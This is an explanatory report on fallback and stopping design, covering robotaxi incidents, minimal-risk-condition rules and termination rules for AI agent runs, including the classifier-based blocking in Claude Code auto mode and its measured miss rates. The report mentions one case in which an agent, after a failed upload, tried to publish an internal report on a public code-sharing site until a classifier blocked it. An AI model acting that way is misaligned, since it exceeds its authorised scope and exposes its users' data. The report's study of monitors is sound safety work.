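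| Design | Parts | Response to a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete driving channels and two voters | Usually drives on with two channels |
| Channel-wise | A main driving system, a fallback, and a monitor that checks both | Stops the car |
| Layer-wise | A main layer and a safety layer, each with its own checker | Drives on if the main layer still works, otherwise stops the car |
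| AD-EYE | A main channel, a supervisor that sets limits for it, and a fallback | Usually stops the car |

Each design also has a stored manoeuvre, such as controlled braking to a halt, that the car carries out when no channel can produce a trusted plan. The model's assumed failure rates are 10⁻⁵ per hour for complex parts and 10⁻⁶ per hour for simple parts, such as voters. In the basic case, common causes account for 12.5% of complex parts' failure rate. A failed part sends wrong output 30% of the time and otherwise goes silent. The stored manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time.

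Over periods of up to 35,000 hours, the layer-wise design was the safest, followed by the channel-wise one. Triple redundancy kept the car running longest if its channels rarely disagreed. When the researchers instead followed each car until it either stopped safely or ended in an unsafe state, AD-EYE and the channel-wise design were the most likely to stop safely. The layer-wise design and triple redundancy keep driving after failures, so they spend more time with reduced protection. The model exaggerates this effect for cars that would be repaired soon after the first failure, because it doesn't include repairs.

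The parameter that mattered most depended on the design:

- For triple redundancy, it was how often healthy channels disagreed. At 10⁻⁶ disagreements per hour, this design was among the most reliable. At 10⁻⁴, it was the least reliable and the least safe of all, because disagreements were more frequent than faults and kept triggering the stored manoeuvre.
- For the layer-wise design, it was the share of failures that produced wrong output instead of silence. A higher share made an unsafe end more likely.
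- For AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, it was the success rate of the stored manoeuvre, since they rely on it more often.

The share of common-cause failures had surprisingly little effect on how likely each design was to end safely. A larger share even lengthened the average time to failure, because the model replaces several separate failures with one shared event, so breakdowns happen less often. This result depends on how the model divides up failures and is not a reason to neglect common causes.

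A longer time to failure can also be misleading. In AD-EYE, nothing checks whether the fallback's plans are correct. When more of the failures were wrong outputs, the car ran for longer on average, partly because a faulty fallback could go unnoticed, leaving the car driving without protection.

Drago and colleagues have not compared the model with real vehicles. The model also omits the time needed to detect a fault and uses the same failure rate for similar parts in every design. Its rankings and the direction of each effect are therefore more informative than its exact figures.

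### What a fallback and a stop each require

A system can stop once it has evidence that something is wrong, but to switch to a fallback it must also establish what still works. The fallback needs power, sensors and up-to-date information that the original fault has not affected. It must also cope with whatever happens while it is in control, so engineers have to test it in many more situations than they would a single stopping manoeuvre.

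A fallback also needs a time limit. If a car is down to one channel with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, driving for another hour carries a risk of 0.001%. A year of continuous driving without repair raises it to about 8%. Someone has to know that the fallback is active, since a failure is much easier to overlook when the system still appears to work normally than when it has stopped.

A stop requires a safe state within reach, and designers have to plan for leftover energy, essential functions and the restart. A fallback can avoid or postpone these problems, and it may tolerate more false alarms. In the cart example, a needless switch interrupts high performance for less than a second, so the monitor can switch early. If the fallback fails too, the system still needs somewhere safe to stop.

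## Whether an automated vehicle should stop, pull over or drive on

An automated car that cannot finish its trip can stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder, or drive on to an exit or a car park. Places farther away are usually safer to stop in, but the car has to keep driving to reach them, perhaps with a fault or in a situation it has misjudged. Since 2023, robotaxis (driverless taxis) have caused trouble by moving when they should have stayed put and by stopping in traffic.

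### The minimal risk condition

The US engineering association SAE publishes *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation that most of the industry uses. It also defines the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. The movement that gets the vehicle there is a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies these manoeuvres and sets requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

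A "minimal risk condition" does not have to carry the lowest possible risk. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that J3016 requires only a reduced risk of a crash and excludes safety from its scope. In January 2020, the glossary entry *Minimal risk condition* from BSI, the British standards body, described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. The June 2020 version requires only a reduction in risk.

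These definitions leave open whether a stop in a live traffic lane is good enough. To address this question, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed splitting the term in two in a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022). The attainable condition is the best one the car can reach given its faults. The expected condition is the one a working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road.

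If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys important sensors, the car may also be able only to stop in its lane. But the rest of the vehicle still works, and an undamaged driving system would have reached the shoulder, so in Smith's terms the system has failed, even if it did the best it could.

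Smith's argument depends on the difference between SAE levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system itself must reach the minimal risk condition. If that condition is whatever the system can manage, any system that reliably stops will count as level 4, however badly it stops. Smith therefore wants a minimum requirement that the car stop outside active traffic lanes unless the vehicle or the road prevents it. He concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

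International rules have not settled whether an automated vehicle should stop, pull over or drive on. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver stays available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car stops, normally in its lane. A broader regulation on automated driving systems is close to adoption. Governments voted for it in June 2026, and an official told AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News. It will be adopted as Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, according to the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

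The new rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). They also use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the rules, explains that the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

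In April 2026, SAE pointed out in *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* that the text does not require a report when a car reaches the minimal risk condition (MRC) in an unsafe place, and does not define such a place. A fleet could therefore regularly stop in fast traffic and still have a clean record with regulators.

### Comparing the harms

The usual compromise is a fallback that only has to work until the car reaches a good place to stop. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019), an industry paper, has a "park vehicle" category for cars that cannot complete their trip but can still steer, brake and detect obstacles well enough to park.

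A second failure on the way is very unlikely because the fallback runs only briefly. There is more doubt about whether the fallback will take over successfully (its coverage).

A simple rule brings these considerations together. The car should stop at once if

S + r_s·T_s < (1 − c)·L + r_f·T_f

The left side is the expected harm of stopping now, and the right side is the expected harm of driving on. The table gives the terms and two illustrative cases, in units where a serious high-speed crash counts as 1. On the motorway, the car can stop in its lane or drive for two minutes to the next exit. In the car park, it can stop in the aisle or look for a bay.

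| Term | Meaning | Motorway | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Harm of the stop itself, such as a rear-end collision | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| r_s | Risk per minute while standing | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| T_s | Minutes until someone moves the car | 20 | 20 |
| c | Chance that the fallback works | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| L | Harm if the fallback fails | 1 | 0.1 |
| r_f | Risk per minute while driving on | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
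| T_f | Minutes of further driving | 2 | 2 |
| S + r_s·T_s | Stop at once | 0.045 | 0.0007 |
| (1 − c)·L + r_f·T_f | Drive on | 0.022 | 0.0022 |

On the motorway, the risk from stopping is 0.005 + 0.002 × 20 = 0.045, and the risk from driving on is 0.02 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.022, so the car should drive to the exit. Stopping becomes the better choice if c falls below about 0.957. A fallback that fails once in 50 attempts is therefore reliable enough to justify driving on, but one that fails once in 20 is not. Stopping is also better if someone can move the car in less than 8.5 minutes.

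In the car park, stopping is about three times better with the same fallback. Other cars move slowly and can go around a stopped vehicle, so stopping in the aisle does almost no harm. The fallback would have to work more than 99.5% of the time to be worth using.

The rule also works for more than two options if the total risk is calculated for each. Suppose that the motorway also has a shoulder the car can reach in 15 seconds, that this manoeuvre works 99% of the time, and that standing there carries a risk of 0.0005 per minute. The total risk of pulling over is then about 0.020, made up of 0.01 for a possible failure, 0.00025 for the driving and 0.01 for 20 minutes of standing. That is slightly less than the total for driving to the exit, but the estimates are too rough for the difference to mean much. The exit's total also leaves out the risk of standing there afterwards, which should be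 small.

These harms, like those of a false stop, can fall on other people, for example when a car in a live lane holds up an ambulance. The hardest number to obtain is c, because if the car's assessment of its situation is wrong, its estimate of its chances of getting out of that situation will be wrong too.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had no one on board. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what followed from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. He counts from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

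- 0 seconds: the car strikes the woman at about 30 km/h. Its collision detection wrongly registers a side impact.
- 1.78 seconds: the car comes to a stop with the woman underneath.
- 1.83 seconds: it sets off again to pull over.
- Within 5 seconds: remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is already moving.
- 5.8 seconds: the car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down.
- 8.8 seconds: it comes to rest after dragging her for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

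The car did not recognise why its wheel was slipping. Without the slip it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. It attributed the car's decision to move to three errors, listed in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

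The harm comparison strongly favoured staying put. The car had already stopped, so S was zero. On a street with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h), standing for 20 minutes might carry a risk of 0.0005 per minute, for a total of 0.01. If injury to a struck person under the car counts as 1, even a 5% chance that someone was there would give moving an expected harm of at least 0.05. These numbers are illustrative. But a car that classifies the collision as a side impact will estimate that chance as near zero, and the comparison will then favour clearing the road.

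The car could also have waited for someone to look. With the same numbers, a minute's wait has an expected loss of 0.0005, and the remote staff, once connected, could see and hear what had happened. Koopman recommends such a wait after any detected collision, and says that a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

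Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way, because city officials and residents had complained for months about the cars blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. The investigators also stressed that there would have been no accident if the other driver had not hit the woman first. Koopman accepts that this is narrowly true, but replies that other people will inevitably cause dangerous situations and that an automated vehicle has to respond to them reasonably.

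The investigation was not fully independent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The findings against the company are therefore the easiest to trust. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, the agency said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their meeting the morning after the crash.

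### Closed lanes on California freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering freeway rides in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It returned to freeways in July with updated software.

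On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back traffic in all lanes, in this case so that others could clear debris. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" based on repeated incursions into construction zones, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

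These were missed stops, because the cars drove on when they should have held back or left the lane. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a news report reposted by Freedom Bunker, quotes the June recall filing, which gives two possible causes. Cars entered construction zones by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or because they did not recognise the zone. In the first case, the car makes the comparison but gives too little weight to L, which is very large when people are working on foot behind the cones. In the second, the car never makes the comparison.

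The traffic break also shows that the risk of standing still depends heavily on what other traffic is doing. Stopping alone on a freeway is dangerous because other vehicles approach at full speed. Behind a row of patrol cars, all the traffic is slowing or standing, so both S and r_s are small. A car that applies a fixed penalty to stopping on freeways would not account for this difference.

Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which California could not have required. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*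 (2026), offers some outside support for Waymo's record, finding that its crash rate per million miles is falling.

A low crash rate can be consistent with the DMV's finding, because construction closures make up a small part of driving and a fleet could handle them badly for a long time without much effect on its average crash rate. The DMV's best evidence is that cars were again entering closures after a recall and a software update meant to prevent this. The error is also hard to call isolated, because three cars made it at the same place. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, much as the two inertial units on Ariane 5 did.

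### Two evenings when many cars stopped

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

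The stopped cars looked as if they had broken down. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes them standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the junction outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It also pointed out that the failed lights had caused gridlock and that the city had asked residents to stay at home. It eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over and park, so that it could return them to their depots in waves. This account is plausible, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But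 it means that the main weakness was Waymo's own procedure, which made a car's progress depend on how many others were requesting confirmation.

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At about 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, had stopped moving (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

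Some cars had stopped in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road. Their doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one passenger who saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually left the car without help. Chinese media reported that others waited nearly two hours.

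The official cause is given only as "system failure", and Baidu did not comment at first. A Chinese press article published 100 days later, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions. If this account is right, the cars may still have been able to detect their surroundings, steer and brake, and most of them should have driven on to a safer place.

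The same article describes a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, that would rule out such a design. It would require the car to respond reasonably with its own systems when communications are unreliable or remote assistance fails. Apollo Go had meanwhile suspended its service in Wuhan, and most of its cars there were still in storage in July. Later that month, China began authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

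Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has since defended the service's overall record, saying in November that it was about ten times as safe as human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). If he was counting crashes or injuries, the evening in Wuhan would barely change the figure, because a hundred blocked lanes without a casualty add little to either count, although they strand passengers and can delay emergency services.

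### The queue for human help

A single stopped car is manageable because staff are free to deal with it. When many cars stop at once, the same staff have to deal with all of them, so each car stays stopped for longer. T_s in the harm comparison therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped.

Suppose one member of staff can answer an average of *b* requests per minute, and requests arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per minute. In the standard queueing model, the average time from a request to its answer is 1/(*b* − *a*) minutes, as long as *a* is smaller than *b*. If *b* is 1, a car waits an average of 2 minutes when *a* is 0.5, 10 minutes when *a* is 0.9 and 100 minutes when *a* is 0.99. If a surge in requests pushes *a* above *b*, the backlog grows by an average of *a* − *b* requests per minute, and waiting times keep rising for as long as the surge lasts.

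The same effect occurs on a larger scale in a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff who each answer one request per minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes. The staff receive 10 requests per minute and can answer 20, so cars hardly wait. In a blackout, each car asks once every 20 minutes of driving. The staff then receive 50 requests per minute, and the queue at first grows by 30 cars per minute. After ten minutes, about 240 cars are standing still.

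A real queue of this kind eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no further requests. This happens when only 400 cars are still moving, since they send the 20 requests per minute that the staff can answer. The other 600 cars stand at junctions, each waiting 30 minutes for a decision that takes one minute. The standing cars may also block the road for others, which then have to ask for help more often. If each car sends a request every 10 minutes of driving, only 200 cars keep moving.

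It is sensible for each of these cars to pause briefly at a dark junction for a second opinion, and a test with one car would show a wait of about a minute. The danger arises only when a common cause makes all the cars request one at the same time.

Stopped cars also face a second queue, for physical recovery. In the motorway example, help took 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop at the same time and ten crews each need 20 minutes per car, the last car is cleared after 200 minutes and the average wait is 110 minutes. The expected harm of stopping rises from 0.045 to 0.225 per car, and stopping immediately is the better choice only if the fallback's chance of success is below about 78%, instead of 96%. A fleet-wide fault can therefore justify using a much less reliable fallback than the same fault in a single car, unless the fault also disables the fallback in every car, in which case they have to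 stop wherever they are.

Operators can hire more staff, but in the example they would need more than 50 people for a surge that may come once a year. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car asks for help only once an hour during a blackout, the fleet sends about 17 requests per minute, which 20 people can answer. Waymo took this approach when it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

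A car that asks remote staff less often has to rely more on its own judgement. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the staff used to correct the car, and Waymo's account does not include that figure. Fewer requests will mean more mistakes if the staff often stopped the car from pulling out in front of someone, but if they almost always agreed with it, the requests mostly caused delays.

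Koopman favours a different remedy, a human safety driver in each car, who he says would have mitigated or prevented many of the mass strandings. No car would then have to queue for help. But paying a driver removes most of the economic reason for a driverless taxi, so companies are unlikely to adopt this remedy beyond testing.

His advice that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision is compatible with the experience of the blackout, where waiting for remote staff was the problem, because the two situations put very different loads on the queue. Collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars in the same minute, so waiting after each one adds few requests, and the answer can save a life. When the power fails, hundreds of signals go dark, and a car can usually cross those intersections safely without help. A fleet that reserves human confirmation for rare, unrelated and serious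 events will usually have someone free to answer.

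## Limits and blocked actions that end an AI agent's run

An AI agent normally ends its run by giving a final answer instead of calling another tool. If it never does, the harness has to end the run. It can limit turns, time or money, check for repetition, or test whether further work still improves the result. A harness can also block a single action, but it needs a rule for when blocked actions should end the whole run.

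### Caps on turns, time and money

A turn cap ends an agent's run after a fixed number of turns. In each turn, the model reads the history so far and requests a tool call, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history. Most developers build agents with frameworks, libraries that supply this loop, and the common frameworks offer caps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an iteration limit in LangChain, a recursion limit in LangGraph and a turn limit in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its turn limit. Developers can also set timeouts and budgets.

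A turn cap controls cost poorly because the model rereads the whole history on every turn, and that history keeps growing. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model then reads about 2.6 million tokens over 50 turns and about 10 million over 100, so doubling the turns roughly quadruples the reading. A budget limits cost directly, but it doesn't limit what the tools do to the outside world, and an agent can send hundreds of unwanted emails for a few dollars. A time limit includes time spent waiting, so it can end a run in the middle of a slow but useful test.

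A cap stops an agent at a fixed limit, whether the agent is making slow progress or none. Suppose one agent fixes two of 100 failing software tests each turn and another fixes none. With a cap of 30 turns, the harness stops the first agent when it has fixed 60 tests, and the second after 30 wasted turns. With a cap of 60, the first agent finishes after 50 turns, but the second wastes all 60.

### Loops that no cap covers

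A cap helps only if it applies to the loop that fails to stop. Hou and colleagues call a loop an "infinite agentic loop" if it can keep calling models or tools, or passing work between agents, without an effective bound. In one project they examined, the program calls the model again whenever its last reply requested a web search, and adds each request to the history. The loop ends when a reply contains no search request, but nothing forces it to end. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty reply by adding an instruction to give a real answer and trying again, with no limit on attempts.

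The researchers built a tool called IAL-Scan that finds such loops by analysing source code without running it:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops, exits and limits, including steps that a framework performs behind the scenes.
2. It links these into a graph and looks for cycles, in which the program can return to an earlier step.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can reach and that repeat something costly or make the history grow.
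4. It works out what decides whether each cycle continues, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
5. A language model discards candidates that look harmless, such as loops in test code.

The fourth step distinguishes IAL-Scan from a simple search for missing limits. If an evaluator keeps sending work back to an agent, a cap of ten turns on the agent limits each attempt but not the number of attempts. An exit that depends on the model's reply doesn't count as a bound either.

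Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, the language model reduced them to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. Of the 68, 45 were in projects built with LangGraph or AutoGen. Both frameworks create loops through library calls, so a developer may not see a loop in the code. The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

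The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, and the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked loops that two other methods had reported, they found seven that IAL-Scan had missed. The tool also doesn't cover agents that stay within their limits but make no progress. But the reviewers confirmed each case by reading the code, so the study counts loops that could run without limit and doesn't measure how often they do. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default budgets and apply them to the entire loop, instead of leaving each limit to the developer.

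### Repetition and lack of progress

A harness can also compare each tool call with earlier ones and end the run after, say, three identical calls with identical results. This catches the simplest loops early. But it can also stop an agent that has good reason to keep checking the status of a long download, and it misses an agent that keeps rewording the same failed search.

Comparing meanings can catch the reworded search. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried this on a loop in which one model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it. After each draft, the harness calculates an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the draft's meaning, and compares it with the previous one:

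distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

A distance near zero means that the draft has hardly changed in meaning. From the second draft on, the harness checks four conditions in order, and the first one that holds ends the loop:

1. The critic has approved the draft.
2. The last two distances are both below 0.06.
3. A quality score, which another model assigns, has not risen since the previous draft.
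4. The loop has reached its limit of six rounds.

Developers can switch off any of the first three conditions but not the fourth, so the loop always ends. In one example, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the second condition ended the loop at the fourth draft.

Shrivastava tested several stopping rules on 60 questions that require facts from more than one document. The system first generated all six drafts for each question. Shrivastava then applied each rule to the same drafts to find where it would have stopped the system.

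| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality score, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions 2 and 4 only | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four conditions | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The full cascade stopped after fewer rounds than the version without quality scores, but it used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds because it scored each draft. Scoring raised token use to about 10,600 per round, from about 1,800 for writing and criticism alone. The version without scores used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with almost the same quality, although the quality measurements varied too much to rule out a small loss.

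Stopping after one draft did better than either version. It used the fewest tokens of any rule and scored highest among those that didn't use hindsight, though the quality improvement could be due to chance. Even a plain cap of three rounds saved more tokens than comparing meanings. A lower cap would have worked better than a more complex rule for these questions, but this may not hold for long tasks, because the answers were short, a single draft often settled them, and one small model did the writing, criticism and scoring.

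The last row suggests that some drafts were considerably better than others and that none of the practical rules could identify them. Part of the gain comes from scoring errors, because the highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high by chance. Comparing meanings also cannot show whether a draft stopped changing because it is finished or because the models are stuck on a mistake.

A more direct test is possible for research agents, which search a document collection repeatedly before they answer, because the harness can check whether each search finds anything new. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) studied seven such agents, asking each for a provisional answer at every step without affecting the run. Most came close to their final accuracy within several steps but kept searching, increasingly retrieving documents they had already seen. In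 one run the answer was available after eight steps, but the agent took 23. Two agents kept improving gradually, however, so a low cap that suited the others would have made those two less accurate.

The group built a controller that calculates four signals at each step:

- novelty, the share of retrieved documents that the agent has not seen before
- coverage, the average over the question's criteria, where a fully covered criterion counts as 1 and a partly covered one as 0.5
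- the difference in meaning between the current search query and the previous one
- the similarity between the query and the original question, as a guard against drifting off topic

Suppose a search returns five documents and the agent has already seen four of them, so novelty is 0.2. The agent can probably answer now if coverage is high, but if coverage is low, it is more likely searching in the wrong place. A language model uses the signals to either let the agent continue, give it a very different query, or make it answer.

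On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with short answers, the controller cut an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. One agent went from 78 searches to 34, while its accuracy rose from 38% to 48%. Another agent, which had tended to stop too early, searched more with the controller.

Stopping early also caused agents to miss some relevant documents. Among the runs that the controller cut short, 35% found more relevant documents than the same agent did without the controller, but 18% found fewer. On a second set of questions, the controller reduced one agent's searches from 25.5 to 12.5, and the share of relevant documents it found fell from 52% to 43%. Low novelty can mean that the evidence is exhausted, or that the agent has not yet tried the query that would have found more.

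### When the harness refuses an action

The rules so far judge the run as a whole, but a harness can also check each action before carrying it out. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode it asks the user to approve most such actions. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, sets out what follows a refusal:

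- The harness does not carry out the action. It returns the refusal to the agent with the reason, and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.
- The agent can continue the task within that boundary.
- After three refusals in a row, or 20 in the whole session, the harness stops the model and calls the user.
- If there is no user to call, because a script started the agent, the harness terminates the process.

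Blocking a single action lets the run continue, much as shutting off a faulty motor lets a steer-by-wire car keep steering. In a case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. The danger came from the agent's fallback, and the task could continue without it.

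The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that checks only what was flagged. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

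The harness refuses an action only if both stages object, as in two-out-of-two voting, so there are fewer false stops but more missed stops. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### How often false blocks would end a run

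If the classifier wrongly blocks a harmless action with probability q, the chance of at least one false block in n checked actions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.004 and n = 500, this probability is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%. A harness that ended the run at the first refusal would therefore stop most long runs because of a false block. Under Anthropic's rule, a false block usually leads to only one retry, so F in the threshold formula is small and the classifier can refuse on weaker evidence.

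The limit of 20 refusals leaves plenty of room for false blocks. At the same rate, an agent would take 5,000 checked actions on average to meet 20 of them. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an agent at Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. That agent would have needed a checked action every five seconds to reach 5,000. With the first stage alone, an agent would meet a false block about every 12 actions and reach the limit after about 235.

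Three false blocks in a row are very unlikely to occur by chance. The probability is 0.004³ for any three given actions and about 1 in 31,000 over 500 actions. Three consecutive blocks more likely mean that the agent keeps pursuing something the user has not authorised, or that the classifier keeps misjudging the task. A person can resolve either problem. The limit of 20 total blocks catches refusals spread over a long session, where permitted actions keep resetting the consecutive count.

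All of this assumes that false blocks are independent, which may not be true. If the classifier doesn't recognise a company's own server as trusted, it may refuse every upload to it. An agent that has just been blocked is also likely to try something similar. Suppose a false block gives the next action a 50% chance of another, while the overall rate stays at 0.4%. The chance of at least one false block in 500 actions falls from 87% to about 63%, because the blocks come in bunches. But the chance of three in a row rises from 1 in 31,000 to about 22%, so the shorter limit could end many more runs than we would expect if false blocks were independent.

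The 0.4% figure may also understate how often the classifier falsely blocks the actions it checks. Some actions, such as reading files, never go to the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 test actions included them. If half of the test actions were unchecked, the rate per checked action would be 0.8%, and the chance of at least one false block in 500 checked actions would rise to 98%.

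For a rough comparison, Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software firm Gusto since mid-May 2026 contained a refusal, correct or not. If false blocks occurred independently in 0.4% of checked actions, they alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked actions each. If Gusto's sessions were typically much longer, its false blocks must have been rarer than 0.4% or more clustered within certain sessions.

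### Changes since March 2026

The limits of three and 20 were still in place in August, but the description of what follows had changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the program "falls back to manual approvals" when it reaches either limit. The run can then continue, more slowly, as long as the user approves the agent's actions. The wording may have changed more than the behaviour, because Anthropic's launch post in March, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, already said that repeated blocks would eventually bring up a permission prompt. The August post gives no new rate of false blocks and doesn't mention runs without a user.

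The rule now affects many more people because auto mode became the default on individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

The August figures also raise doubts about handing control back to the user. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If users behave like this when the harness hands them control after the twentieth refusal, they will catch fewer dangerous commands than auto mode would have.

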